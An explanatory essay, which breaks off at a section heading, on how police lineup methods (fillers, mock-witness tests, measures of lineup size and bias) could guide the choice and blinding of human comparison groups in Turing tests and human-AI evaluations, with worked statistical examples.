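# What police lineup research teaches about choosing and blinding human comparison groups for AI

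## How a police lineup and a human–AI comparison resemble each other

A police lineup tests an eyewitness's memory. Police show the eyewitness a person they suspect of the crime, together with several people they know are innocent. They ask whether the culprit is there, and the eyewitness may pick one person or nobody. Lineups can use live people, but most in the United States use photographs.

Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) often do something similar when they put an AI system among human participants and ask judges to tell them apart, or set the system's work beside people's work and ask which is better. In both fields, the outcome depends on who the other people are, which cues reveal the member being tested, and who knows beforehand which member that is. Psychologists have studied these questions in lineup experiments since the 1970s, and AI evaluators may be able to use their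 findings.

### The parts of a lineup

The suspect is the lineup member the police are testing, and the culprit is the person who committed the crime. The police hold a lineup because the suspect may not be the culprit. The other members are fillers, and the administrator is the officer who runs the procedure. *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups* (Steblay and Wells, 2020) gives the core rule for building a lineup, which is to include one suspect and at least five fillers who do not make the suspect stand out.

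Fillers expose some of an eyewitness's errors, because the police know that any choice of a filler is wrong. When an eyewitness picks the suspect, the police cannot tell from the choice alone whether it is right. *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of a 2017 address by the psychologist Gary Wells, reports that eyewitnesses in 6,734 real police lineups picked the suspect about 41% of the time, a filler about 24% and nobody about 35%. At least 37% of the choices of a suspect or filler (24 out of 65) were therefore mistakes. Some of the suspect choices were presumably mistakes too, but nobody can count those directly.

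Fillers also protect an innocent suspect from guesses. If the police show a single photograph to an eyewitness who remembers little but wants to help, any guess lands on the suspect. The US Supreme Court warned of this danger in *Simmons v. United States* in 1968. If the police add five fillers who all fit the eyewitness's description of the culprit, a random guess lands on the suspect one time in six, and otherwise it lands on someone the police will not charge. Steblay and Wells describe good fillers as siphoning mistaken choices away from the suspect.

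How well a lineup protects an innocent suspect depends on its fillers. *Evaluating Lineups You Or Others Have Created*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, makes this point central to any analysis of fairness. If four of the five fillers plainly do not fit the description, a witness who guesses is really choosing between two people, and the innocent suspect's risk of being picked rises from one in six to one in two, even though the lineup still has six faces. Researchers check for this with mock witnesses, people who did not see the crime and try to find the suspect anyway.

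With good fillers, we can estimate a rough upper limit on how often eyewitnesses pick an innocent suspect, an error nobody can observe directly. In a fair six-person lineup, an innocent suspect should be picked about a fifth as often as the five fillers combined. In the field studies, eyewitnesses picked a filler in about 24% of all lineups. Even if every suspect had been innocent, eyewitnesses would have picked the suspect in about 5% of lineups. This estimate assumes that every lineup was fair, so poor fillers would make the true figure higher.

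### The lineup as an experiment

In 1990 Wells and Luus argued that a lineup is a kind of psychology experiment, and that police should run it like one. The officer is the experimenter and the eyewitness is the subject. The instructions to the eyewitness are the protocol, the suspect is the stimulus, and the choice and placement of lineup members are the design.

Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, based their official recommendations for the American Psychology/Law Society on the likeness between a lineup and an experiment, which they trace through each stage. The police start with the hypothesis that the suspect is the culprit. They collect materials, arrange them, instruct the eyewitness, show the lineup, record the response and then decide whether it should change their view of the suspect. Anything that can spoil an experiment at one of these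 stages can spoil a lineup at the same stage. An officer who presses the eyewitness to choose somebody creates a demand characteristic, a hint about the behaviour the experimenter wants. Asking questions about the suspect and none about the fillers is confirmation bias. An officer who makes it obvious which member is the suspect reveals the hypothesis. One who writes a report when the eyewitness picks the suspect but ignores a failure to choose is recording data selectively.

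Psychologists pressed the point because mistaken identifications can lead to the conviction of innocent people. Wells and colleagues report that of the first 40 people in the United States whom DNA evidence cleared after conviction, 36 had been convicted in cases with mistaken eyewitness identification. They concentrated on causes that the justice system can control, such as instructions and filler selection, rather than those it cannot, such as the lighting at the scene. AI evaluators are in an even better position because they control almost everything about their tests.

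Lineup research adds fifty years of work on one awkward design, in which a single tested member is placed among people chosen for comparison, and the choice of those people can decide the result. Researchers comparing AI with humans could get much of the same advice directly from experimental psychology, but general textbooks on experiments have less advice on how to pick the comparison people or check that they are serving their purpose.

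Statisticians have borrowed the police lineup to test whether a pattern in a chart is real or a product of chance. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) and *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) describe the method. A computer generates "null" charts from data in which the suspected pattern does not exist. The analyst places the real chart at random among them and asks an observer who has not seen it to pick the odd one out. With *m* charts in all, an observer who sees no difference will pick the real one with probability 1/*m*. With 20 charts, that probability is 5%, and the chance that two independent observers both pick the real chart by luck is 1 in 400.

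The statisticians have one large advantage, which is that a computer can generate their fillers to an exact specification of what "nothing unusual" looks like. An evaluator of AI can't generate people this way, and so has to decide which people represent the ordinary case and then recruit them.

No published work appears to have applied lineup methods to human–AI comparisons. Recent research involving both AI and lineups tends to study the use of AI in police lineups. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), for example, concerns police lineups built around a face that software retrieved from a large gallery. The case for using lineup methods to test AI therefore rests largely on inference. The design logic carries over fairly well, but the effect sizes may not, because recognising a face from a crime is a different mental task from judging a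 conversation.

### Two kinds of human–AI comparison

Some comparisons test indistinguishability, meaning whether judges can tell an AI system from people better than chance. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduced the best-known example, the Turing test, as a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator questions both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before, which made the man's performance the standard for the machine. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a right answer after five minutes of questioning.

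In current three-party tests, a judge talks to one human and one AI system and decides which is the human. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran the most prominent of these tests. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges chatted with both parties in a split screen for five minutes, or 15 in a replication, knowing that exactly one was an AI. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of trials in which judges pick the AI as the human. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached 73%, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%.

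In a two-party test, the judge talks to one participant, with no human alongside for comparison, and says "human" or "machine". Turing also mentioned this form and likened it to an oral examination. It resembles showing an eyewitness a single photograph and has a similar weakness. A judge who calls nearly everyone human will pass nearly every machine, and the evaluator will notice only if the same judge also talks to real humans in other rounds. The three-party format removes this problem by making the judge choose which of two participants is human. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) used both forms, with one chat window for the two-party test and two for the three-party test.

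Larger groups look more like a lineup, at least in format. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), several humans and several AI agents held timed group discussions, and then all of them tried to say which of the others were human. But a police lineup has only one suspect. Putting several AI systems in a group makes a correct guess by chance more likely, just as filling a lineup with suspects would leave the police unable to recognize any choice as a mistake.

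Other comparisons test how well a system performs against a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people. Suppose an AI system answers 70 of 100 medical questions correctly, while specialists average 80 and first-year students average 45. A headline could report that the system failed or succeeded, depending on which group is the baseline. Sometimes an answer key determines the scores. When judges instead compare pieces of work, ideally without knowing who produced them, the comparison is more like a lineup.

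The table matches the parts of a lineup to their counterparts.

| Police lineup | Turing test | Performance comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | AI system | AI system |
| Culprit | No real counterpart, since the evaluator knows which participant is the AI | No real counterpart |
| Fillers | Comparison humans who talk to the judge | Comparison humans who do the same tasks |
| Eyewitness | Judge, or "interrogator" | Judge who rates the work, or an answer key |
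| Administrator | Person who runs the test | Person who runs the test |
| Instructions to the eyewitness | What judges hear about the participants | Task instructions and marking rules |
| Choice of a filler | Judge takes a human for the AI | None |
| Blank lineup, made up of fillers with no suspect | Panel with no AI in it | Human work set against other human work |

The word "witness" can cause confusion because Turing-test papers use it for the participants whom the judge questions and chooses between, whereas the eyewitness in a lineup does the choosing. The papers' usage goes back to Turing, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses conversations from Jones and Bergen's work to test AI systems as judges, follows it too.

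### Where the likeness breaks

Police do not know whether their suspect is guilty, but evaluators know which participant is the AI and can mark every judge's answer right or wrong. In this respect a Turing test is closer to a laboratory lineup study, in which researchers stage a crime and know who did it. Evaluators can also recruit hundreds of judges, whereas a real crime may have only one eyewitness, a limit on the analogy that Wells and colleagues acknowledge. But an administrator who knows the answer can give it away, a risk that double-blind procedures are designed to prevent.

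The judge's task differs too. An eyewitness compares faces with the memory of one particular person, while a judge in a Turing test has only a general idea of how people and machines write, much like a mock witness with a vague description. The result so depends on how good that idea is. Rathi, Bergen and Jones make this point in *Judging the Judges*, where they treat the Turing test as a test of the judge as well as the machine.

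Comparison humans are also more active than the fillers in a photo lineup, who do nothing. In the two-window version of *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, the human was supposed to help the judge find the AI, and both earned a bonus if the judge succeeded.

The most important difference is whether the evaluator should remove whatever makes the target stand out. A suspect who stands out for reasons unrelated to the eyewitness's memory risks being falsely identified, so police should choose fillers who remove that contrast. When an AI system stands out, the contrast may be what the evaluator wants to measure. If evaluators removed every contrast between the system and the humans, judges would perform at chance and the test would measure nothing.

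### Irrelevant and relevant cues

Evaluators therefore have to separate relevant cues, which are part of the property under test, from irrelevant ones, which let a judge pick out the AI but have nothing to do with that property. In a test of conversational ability, losing the thread of a joke is a relevant cue, while a label left in the chat window or a reply that always arrives after exactly two seconds is irrelevant.

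Turing made this distinction in 1950. Players typed their answers so that tone of voice could not help the interrogator, and Turing saw no reason to penalise a machine for failing to shine in "beauty competitions". Arithmetic was harder to classify. Critics expected the machine's accuracy at sums to give it away, and Turing replied that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. In one of his specimen exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low. That mistake is a good move for a machine trying to pass as human, but it would count as an error in a performance comparison.

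Style is the difficult case today, because whether to remove differences in style depends on what the test is meant to measure. UC San Diego reports that GPT-4.5's win rate was 73% when its instructions gave it a human character to play, and 36% without such instructions. The model was the same but presented itself differently, so its knowledge and reasoning ability can hardly explain the gap. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". In a test of humanlikeness, tone and small errors are relevant cues, and removing them would ruin the test. An evaluator who wants to know whether judges can tell human reasoning from machine reasoning would have better grounds for removing them, perhaps by having an editor put all the answers into one house style.

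## Measuring how many lineup members are plausible choices

Lineup researchers test whether irrelevant cues give the suspect away by asking mock witnesses, who did not see the crime, to guess who the suspect is. If they pick the suspect more often than chance would predict, something other than memory points to the suspect, and a real eyewitness could have followed the same cue.

The psychologists Doob and Kirshenbaum devised this test for a Canadian criminal case, *R v. Shatford*, and published it in 1973. The case turned on one eyewitness, who had picked the suspect from a lineup of twelve even though all she could say about the culprit was that he was attractive. *Lineup Construction and Lineup Fairness*, by Malpass, Tredoux and McQuiston-Surrett, describes the procedure. Doob and Kirshenbaum first asked 20 people who knew nothing about the case to rate the looks of everyone in the lineup,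 and the suspect scored well above every filler. Then they showed mock witnesses a photograph of the lineup and the eyewitness's description. If the mock witnesses had been guessing, about one in twelve of them, or roughly two people, would have picked the suspect, but fourteen did.

Later accounts differ on the number of mock witnesses. Malpass and colleagues give both 23 and 22, while Tredoux's *Statistical Considerations when Determining Measures of Lineup Size and Lineup Bias* (1999) gives 21, and a lineup of six instead of twelve. The conclusion holds either way. If 23 mock witnesses chose at random from twelve lineup members, fourteen or more would pick the suspect less than once in a billion tries. With 21 mock witnesses and six lineup members, that would happen less than once in a million tries.

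### Running the task

The administrator first decides what to tell the mock witnesses, which is usually the description the eyewitness gave the police. If several eyewitnesses gave conflicting descriptions, each description needs its own test. If the suspect doesn't look much like the description because the police found him some other way, the administrator can ask people similar to the eyewitness to describe the suspect's photograph, then give the mock witnesses the features mentioned most often.

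The simplest version of the task gives people no description. Malpass and colleagues recommend running it alongside a version with a description, because comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much a person has to know to find the suspect. If people can find him without a description, an eyewitness who picks him has not shown any memory of the crime. Malpass and colleagues compare such a lineup to a multiple-choice question whose wrong answers are all obviously wrong.

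The mock witnesses then look at the lineup and pick the person they think is the suspect, and they normally have to choose somebody. When Steblay and Wells ran the task on real police lineups, the experimenters did not know which member was the suspect, and they left the room while the participants chose. Finally, the administrator counts how many mock witnesses picked each member.

The amount of description mock witnesses receive can greatly change how often they pick the suspect. Steblay and Wells showed 77 new mock witnesses the 20 lineups that had looked most biased in their tests. With the eyewitness's full description, 46% picked the suspect. When the description gave only race and gender, 18% did, which is close to the one in six expected from guessing. Even with the shorter description, the suspect drew more than a fair share of choices in five of the 20 lineups, and the researchers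 could not easily tell why in four of those.

Steblay and Wells also took 19 lineups in which few mock witnesses had picked the suspect and the eyewitness had given only two to four details. Replacing those details with a fuller description raised the suspect's average share of picks from 11% to 43%. Part of this rise is circular, as Steblay and Wells admit, because the fuller descriptions came from people looking at the suspect's photograph. But the two experiments show that a mock-witness result depends on both the description and the lineup. If the description is only "white male, shaved head", finding that few mock witnesses pick the suspect is weak evidence that the lineup is fair.

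### Bias and size

Researchers check the count for two faults, which they measure as lineup bias and lineup size. Lineup bias is the gap between the share of mock witnesses who pick the suspect and the share expected from guessing, which is 1/*k* in a lineup of *k* people. Lineup size is the number of members who are plausible choices, rather than the total number of members.

A lineup can be biased toward or away from the suspect. If 30 mock witnesses chose at random from a lineup of five, about six would pick the suspect. If only one does, the lineup is biased away from him. This protects an innocent suspect but makes a guilty one more likely to escape identification.

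In 1963, a South African court threw out an eyewitness's identification of three suspects because the lineup had left the eyewitness nobody else to pick. The eyewitness had reported a robbery by three Indian men, and the police had put three Indian suspects in a lineup with three white fillers. Malpass and colleagues give a more absurd example, in which a white suspect stands beside two other white people, one African American, a big dog and a fridge, so at most three of the six are plausible choices.

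A lineup can have too few plausible members without singling out the suspect. Suppose 80 mock witnesses view a six-person lineup. The suspect and two fillers are picked 25 times each, and the other three fillers share the remaining five picks. A simple test would find the lineup biased because the suspect's 31% share is nearly twice the 17% expected from guessing. The problem is that almost nobody considered three of the fillers, so an eyewitness who guesses has about a one in three chance of picking an innocent suspect, rather than one in six.

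Malpass (1981), in *Effective Size and Defendant Bias in Eyewitness Identification Lineups*, proposed correcting for such cases by comparing the suspect's share with one divided by the number of plausible members, rather than by the number of people present. This example has about 3.4 plausible members by the measures below, so guessing among them would give the suspect a 29% share. The actual share of 31% is therefore little evidence of bias against the suspect.

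### The formulas

Let *N* be the number of mock witnesses, *D* the number who pick the suspect, and *p* the share of choices that each member receives.

Functional size, the oldest of the three measures, dates from 1979. It is *N*/*D*, where *N* is the number of mock witnesses and *D* is the number who pick the suspect. If 10 of 20 mock witnesses pick the suspect, functional size is 2, as though the lineup contained only the suspect and one other plausible choice.

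Malpass introduced effective size two years later. The calculation starts with the number of people in the lineup and makes a deduction for each member chosen fewer than the *N*/*k* times expected from guessing. The deduction is the shortfall divided by *N*/*k*, so a filler with half the expected choices lowers the effective size by 0.5. Before doing this calculation, Malpass dropped any filler whom nobody chose. Tredoux objects to that step because an adequate filler can go unchosen by chance, especially when the lineup is large and the mock witnesses are few.

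Tredoux's own measure, *E*, is 1/Σ*p*², or one divided by the sum of the squares of each member's share of the choices. If you draw one mock witness's choice at random, put it back and draw again, that sum is the probability that both choices name the same person. When three members share the choices equally and nobody picks the others, the probability is one third and *E* is 3. *E* ranges from 1 to the number of people in the lineup.

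In an example from Tredoux, 21 mock witnesses view a six-person lineup. Eight pick the suspect, and the fillers get 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 choices. The suspect's share is 8/21, or 38%, and functional size is 21/8, or about 2.6. Random guessing would give each member 3.5 choices on average, so the fillers fall short by 4.5 choices in total. Dividing 4.5 by 3.5 gives about 1.3, so Malpass's effective size is 6 − 1.3, or 4.7. The squares of the six counts add up to 99, and 21 squared is 441, so *E* is 441/99, or about 4.5.

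Functional size and *E* differ so much here because the five fillers are about equally plausible, which gives the lineup a reasonable size, but the suspect stands out from all of them. Functional size reflects only how much the suspect stands out. It is the reciprocal of the suspect's share of the choices, so Malpass and colleagues call it a measure of bias despite its name. Because it ignores how the other choices are distributed among the fillers, it can be badly misleading as a count of plausible members.

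The table shows the measures for Tredoux's example, the lineup with two strong fillers, and two more invented lineups from Malpass and colleagues.

| Choices of the suspect | Choices of the five fillers | Suspect's share | Functional size | Malpass's effective size | Tredoux's *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 38% | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 25, 25, 2, 2, 1 | 31% | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
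| 10 | 21, 20, 4, 3, 1 | 17% | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 50, 20, 20, 5, 4 | 1% | 100 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

In the lineup where the suspect received 10 choices, 60 people took part and one picked nobody. The suspect's share is what guessing would produce, so the functional size is 6, the ideal value for a lineup of six. But two fillers received 41 of the choices, and Malpass and colleagues regard them as the only plausible members, though the suspect could fairly be counted as a third. In the last lineup, the functional size is 100, which is impossible as a count of people in a lineup of six.

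*E* treats all lineup members alike, so it does not show whether the suspect is one of the plausible ones. An administrator therefore needs the suspect's share to check for bias, and either *E* or Malpass's effective size to check the fillers. Choosing between *E* and effective size makes little practical difference. Malpass and colleagues simulated 5,000 lineups for each of many combinations of lineup size and number of mock witnesses, and the two measures correlated at 0.97 or above in every combination. The main advantage of *E* is that statisticians know how it varies from sample to sample, so they can put a margin of error on it.

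### How many mock witnesses are enough

With only 21 mock witnesses, the margins of error are wide. In Tredoux's example, the 95% confidence interval for the suspect's share runs from 0.17 to 0.59. Taking the reciprocals of those limits gives an interval for functional size of about 1.7 to 5.9, which covers everything from a very poor lineup to an almost perfect one. *E* is also uncertain, and Tredoux puts the interval for an estimate of 3.0 from 21 mock witnesses at about 2.3 to 3.7.

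In the example, the interval for the suspect's share just misses the share that guessing would produce, since its lower limit is 0.173 and the chance level is 0.167. Tredoux rounds both to 0.17 and so concludes that the suspect's share might be due to luck. For small samples, Tredoux recommends calculating the exact binomial probability, and by that method eight or more of 21 guessers would pick the suspect only 1.6% of the time. The lineup is probably biased, but nobody could say by how much.

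Tredoux disagrees with researchers who have suggested that about 20 mock witnesses are enough for practical purposes. If the share of mock witnesses who choose the suspect is 0.38, a sample of 20 gives a margin of error of about 0.2 on either side, and a sample of 70 would reduce it to about 0.1. Malpass used about 100 mock witnesses.

Small samples are even less reliable for judging a single filler. One proposed rule is to reject any filler who draws no more than two thirds of the choices expected from guessing. In a ten-person lineup with 30 mock witnesses, that means two choices or fewer. A filler who is as likely to be chosen as anyone else in the lineup would be rejected 41% of the time.

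Very large samples can make even a small bias statistically significant. If 1,000 mock witnesses view a six-person lineup and 19% pick the suspect, the result is significant, although 19% is only slightly above the 17% expected by chance. Critics have objected that anyone could therefore prove a lineup biased by recruiting enough people. Tredoux replies that this is true of every significance test, and that a court must still decide how much bias matters. He is also wary of fixed cut-offs, such as a rule that a lineup is unfair if its effective size is less than half the number of people in it. Under that rule, a six-person lineup with an effective size of 2.9 would fail while one with 3.1 would pass, even though the difference is much smaller than the margin of error.

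### Results from real police lineups

Steblay and Wells showed 190 real six-person lineups from four American cities to 550 mock witnesses, at least 50 of whom judged each lineup. Based on a statistical test of how often the mock witnesses chose the suspect, 43% of the lineups were fair, 33% were biased toward the suspect and 24% were biased away from the suspect. The police knew that researchers were collecting the lineups. When Steblay and Wells added data from four other field studies, 41% of the 365 lineups tested were biased toward the suspect.

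Across the 190 lineups, mock witnesses picked the suspect 21% of the time on average, which is not significantly different from one in six. But the share in individual lineups ranged from zero to 79%. Lineups biased away from the suspect lowered the average without making the others fairer.

### What extra fillers add

Adding people to a small lineup can lower the risk that a witness who is guessing will pick an innocent suspect. Going from six members to twelve halves that risk, from 17% to 8%, if every member is a plausible choice, but some of the added fillers may not be.

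In *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,584 students, who watched short videos of a theft and then viewed lineups of 6, 9 or 12 photographs. The researchers calculated *E* from the students' choices in lineups that did not contain the culprit. These students had a memory of the culprit, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those from mock witnesses.

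| People in the lineup | Average *E* (95% interval) | *E* as a share of the lineup |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.00 (3.74 to 4.25) | 67% |
| 9 | 5.27 (4.59 to 5.95) | 59% |
| 12 | 6.62 (5.23 to 8.01) | 55% |

Doubling the lineup from six people to twelve added only 2.6 plausible members. Each extra filler added a little under half a plausible member on average, compared with two thirds for each person in the lineups of six. A shortage of good fillers can hardly explain the drop, because the researchers made the smaller lineups by removing people from the larger ones. Perhaps a few lookalikes attract most of the mistaken choices, however many other people are in the lineup.

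The students were also more willing to pick somebody from larger lineups. When the culprit was absent, they wrongly picked somebody about 29% of the time from six people and about 41% from twelve. Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated the risk to an innocent suspect by dividing these rates by the number of people in the lineup, which gave 4.9% for six, 4.3% for nine and 3.4% for twelve. The highest and lowest did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Dividing by *E* instead gives about 7%, 7% and 6%, so the extra fillers may have done very little to protect an innocent suspect.

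The culprit varied at random within each broad group, so students viewing the same lineup were often looking for different people. This limits how far the numbers generalize. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that the same lineups could be much less fair if every student had seen the same culprit and that person closely resembled one lineup member.

### Whether mock witnesses predict eyewitnesses

An eyewitness can rely on memory and may pick nobody, while a mock witness has to pick somebody and looks for whoever stands out. A cue that helps a mock witness might therefore be useless to an eyewitness.

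Early attempts to check this gave mixed results. In one study, researchers staged a crime and ran 18 lineups. The share of mock witnesses who picked a given person correlated at 0.64 with the rate at which eyewitnesses mistakenly identified that person, but effective size barely correlated with mistaken identifications. Tredoux found a flaw in the second result. The researchers had treated each of the six people in a lineup as the suspect in turn. All six necessarily had the same effective size, and their average rate of mistaken identification was nearly the same in every lineup, so the study could not have found a link even if one existed. A later staged-crime experiment by Tredoux and two colleagues avoided this problem and found, though with only six lineups, that both the suspect's share and *E* were significantly related to mistaken identifications.

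Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023) made the most serious challenge to the task in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*. They studied a legally backed practice in Germany, where police must alter the photographs of fillers so that nobody can recognise the people in them. One way is to morph two faces into one. Morphing can leave soft patches, shadows and double edges, so the suspect's photograph may be the only one without them.

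In the first experiment, 753 mock witnesses each viewed four lineups of six photographs. About half saw morphed fillers, each an even blend of two faces, and the rest saw unaltered fillers. The instructions warned that the suspect's photograph might stand out, and witnesses had to choose someone. With morphed fillers, 47.5% of choices fell on the suspect and *E* averaged 3.44. With unaltered fillers, the figures were 25% and 4.51. On this evidence, police should stop using morphed fillers in lineups.

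The researchers then ran three more experiments, with eyewitnesses who watched a video of football hooligans attacking a rival fan before viewing the lineups. The second experiment copied the mock-witness task as closely as possible by warning people that the suspect might stand out and discouraging them from picking nobody. The third kept only the warning, and the fourth used ordinary eyewitness instructions with neither. The table covers lineups that showed all six photographs at once. For the eyewitness experiments, it gives the percentage of people who picked an innocent suspect when the culprit was absent.

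| Participants | Warned that the suspect might stand out | Free to pick nobody | Picked the suspect, morphed fillers | Picked the suspect, unaltered fillers | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 753 mock witnesses | Yes | No | 47.5% | 25% | below 0.001 |
| 783 eyewitnesses | Yes | Discouraged | 23% | 17% | 0.021 |
| 760 eyewitnesses | Yes | Yes | 18% | 13% | 0.057 |
| 761 eyewitnesses | No | Yes | 13% | 14% | 0.992 |

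The *p*-values for the eyewitnesses come from a statistical model that estimates the tendency to pick whoever stands out separately from memory and guessing. Under ordinary instructions, morphing had no detectable effect on that tendency. It also had no significant effect in any of the three experiments when eyewitnesses saw the photographs one at a time, an arrangement that makes it harder to notice that one looks different.

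Having a memory of the culprit seems to have mattered at least as much as the two changes in instructions, which are how Menne and colleagues explain the disagreement. Among people who picked somebody from a culprit-absent lineup, morphing raised the suspect's share by 22.5 percentage points for mock witnesses but only by about 8 points for eyewitnesses who had received nearly the same instructions. The change in results from the second experiment to the third is also less clear than the *p*-values make it look, because 0.021 and 0.057 are not far apart and the raw difference between the two kinds of filler hardly changed. The result of the fourth experiment is much stronger.

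Menne and colleagues acknowledge that they compared separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people to different instructions within one experiment. They also tested only the version of the task without a description. Morphing leaves subtle traces in a photograph that an eyewitness searching for a familiar face can easily overlook, whereas an eyewitness who remembers a beard would probably notice if the suspect were the only bearded man in the lineup.

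Evidence from real crimes is also mixed. Steblay and Wells knew what the actual eyewitnesses had decided in their 190 lineups. Overall, none of their fairness measures distinguished the lineups in which eyewitnesses picked the suspect from those in which they picked a filler or nobody. A link did appear when they grouped the lineups by how police had shown the photographs. When eyewitnesses saw all the photographs at once, 46% of suspect picks came from lineups biased toward the suspect, compared with 24% when they saw one photograph at a time. Vague descriptions may have weakened the overall link by making some biased lineups look fair to mock witnesses.

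Malpass and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. They say the task measures the structure of a lineup and is not meant to predict what eyewitnesses will do. An eyewitness's choice depends on memory, the instructions, the pressure to choose, and the lineup itself. Mock witnesses have no memory of the crime and all receive the same instructions, so only the lineup can explain the result. They work like a control group. If they can find the suspect, then an eyewitness who picks the suspect may have done so from memory or from the same cue the mock witnesses used, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

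This defence is sound but limited. A cue that mock witnesses can use is also available to eyewitnesses, which gives a court reason to worry about it. But the German experiments show that eyewitnesses may not use it, so a mock-witness result is not an estimate of how many eyewitnesses a lineup will mislead. Malpass and colleagues accept that the measures need checking against eyewitnesses' behaviour, and they discuss studies that tried to do so in their chapter.

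Menne and colleagues still recommend the task to police, who need to check a lineup before the eyewitness sees it and have no better way to do it. For research, they prefer to measure bias from eyewitnesses' own choices. That requires many people to view the same lineup, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but rarely possible after a real crime. An AI evaluator with hundreds of judges could use the task to check a lineup beforehand and then measure bias from the judges' own choices.

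## Testing a panel of humans and an AI for cues that give the AI away

An evaluator can adapt the mock-witness task to a panel of one AI and several comparison humans. The evaluator recruits people who will not take part in the real test, shows them only the surface features of each panel member's answers, and asks them to pick the AI. If they do better than chance, a real judge who picks the AI may have used the same cues, so that judge's success does not show that the substance of the answers differed.

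Nobody appears to have published the check in this form. But some researchers have built classifiers that use only surface features, and others have asked people and AI systems to judge finished transcripts. Their results suggest that the check would often find cues that give the AI away.

### What the uninformed judges see

In the simplest version, the evaluator replaces every letter with an "x" and keeps the spaces, punctuation, capitals and line breaks, so the judges see only the length of the messages and how each member lays them out. To test timing, the evaluator can play these messages back at their original speed. Spelling needs its own version, perhaps a count of errors per hundred words. Running the versions separately shows which cue needs fixing.

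In a second version, judges first read a stock description of how AI writes, which corresponds to the eyewitness's description of the culprit. For example, the description might be that AI is polite and formal and makes no grammatical mistakes. It should contain nothing specific to the system under test. The judges then see one short reply with little substance from each panel member, such as a greeting. If they can pick out the AI, the stereotype is enough to identify it, which would be a fault in a test of reasoning but not in a test of humanlikeness.

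It is safest to recruit the uninformed judges from the same population as the real ones. Otherwise, a panel could pass a check by people who rarely use AI, but experienced judges could still identify the AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which people recognised AI-written self-descriptions 50–52% of the time, and other work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who write with AI regularly can do far better. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study in which five such people, deciding by majority vote, misjudged one article out of 300.

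### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each of three panels has one AI and five comparison humans. For each panel, 60 uninformed judges see the blanked messages and each pick one member as the AI. If they guessed at random, each member would get about 10 picks. In the first panel, the AI writes in tidy paragraphs while the humans type short, ragged lines. In the second, the evaluator has replaced one of the humans with a technical writer who also writes in tidy paragraphs. The third keeps the technical writer, but the evaluator has told the AI to type casually.

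| Who writes in tidy paragraphs | Picks of the AI | Picks of the five humans | AI's share (95% interval) | Functional size (95% interval) | *E* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 48 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 80% (68–89%) | 1.25 (1.1–1.5) | 1.5 (1.2–2.0) |
| The AI and one human | 25 | 27, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 42% (29–55%) | 2.4 (1.8–3.4) | 2.6 (2.2–3.2) |
| Only one human | 3 | 48, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 5% (1–14%) | 20 (7–96) | 1.5 (1.2–2.0) |

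The intervals for the AI's share are exact binomial intervals, and their reciprocals are the intervals for functional size. *Effective Size with Confidence Intervals from Normal Theory* (2019), from the lineup software r4lineups, gives a formula for the interval around *E*. It estimates the variance of Σ*p*², the reciprocal of *E*, as (4/*N*) × (Σ*p*³ − (Σ*p*²)²). In the first panel, Σ*p*² is 0.648 and Σ*p*³ is 0.512, so the variance is (4/60) × (0.512 − 0.420), or about 0.0061, and the standard error is about 0.078. The 95% limits for Σ*p*² are 0.495 and 0.802, and their reciprocals put *E* between 1.2 and 2.0.

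Such formulas are unreliable in small samples. In the third panel, the usual normal approximation would put the lower confidence limit for the AI's share slightly below zero, which is impossible. Guidance for lineup researchers on CRAN, an archive of statistical software, instead recommends bootstrapping, which means redrawing the observed choices at random many times to see how much each measure varies.

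The first panel is flawed because layout singles out the AI. In the second, the AI's 42% share of picks is still far above the one in six expected from guessing, but the technical writer draws just as many. Under Malpass's correction, which compares the AI's share with 1/*E*, or 38%, there is little sign that the AI stands out from the other plausible choice. The remaining problem is that almost nobody picks the other four humans. The panel of six therefore works as a panel of two, and a real judge who went entirely by layout would be right about half the time. A 45% success rate would be impressive in a fair panel of six, but here it would be no evidence of anything beyond layout.

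In the third panel, the bias runs the other way. Layout draws judges to the technical writer and protects the AI.

Assume that judges who attend only to substance would find the AI 40% of the time in any of these panels, but half of the real judges go by layout instead. The real judges would then find the AI 60% of the time in the first panel (half of 80% plus half of 40%) and about 22% of the time in the third. An irrelevant cue on the AI makes the AI seem easier to tell apart from the humans than it is, and a machine-like cue on a human makes this seem harder than it is.

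Many current tests have only one comparison human, so the evaluator has to check for bias but not for a shortage of plausible members. On a panel of two, at least 39 of the 60 uninformed judges (65%) would have to pick the AI for the result to differ significantly from guessing. A cue that raised their accuracy to 60% would probably go undetected, so these tests need more uninformed judges.

### Classifiers that use only the surface

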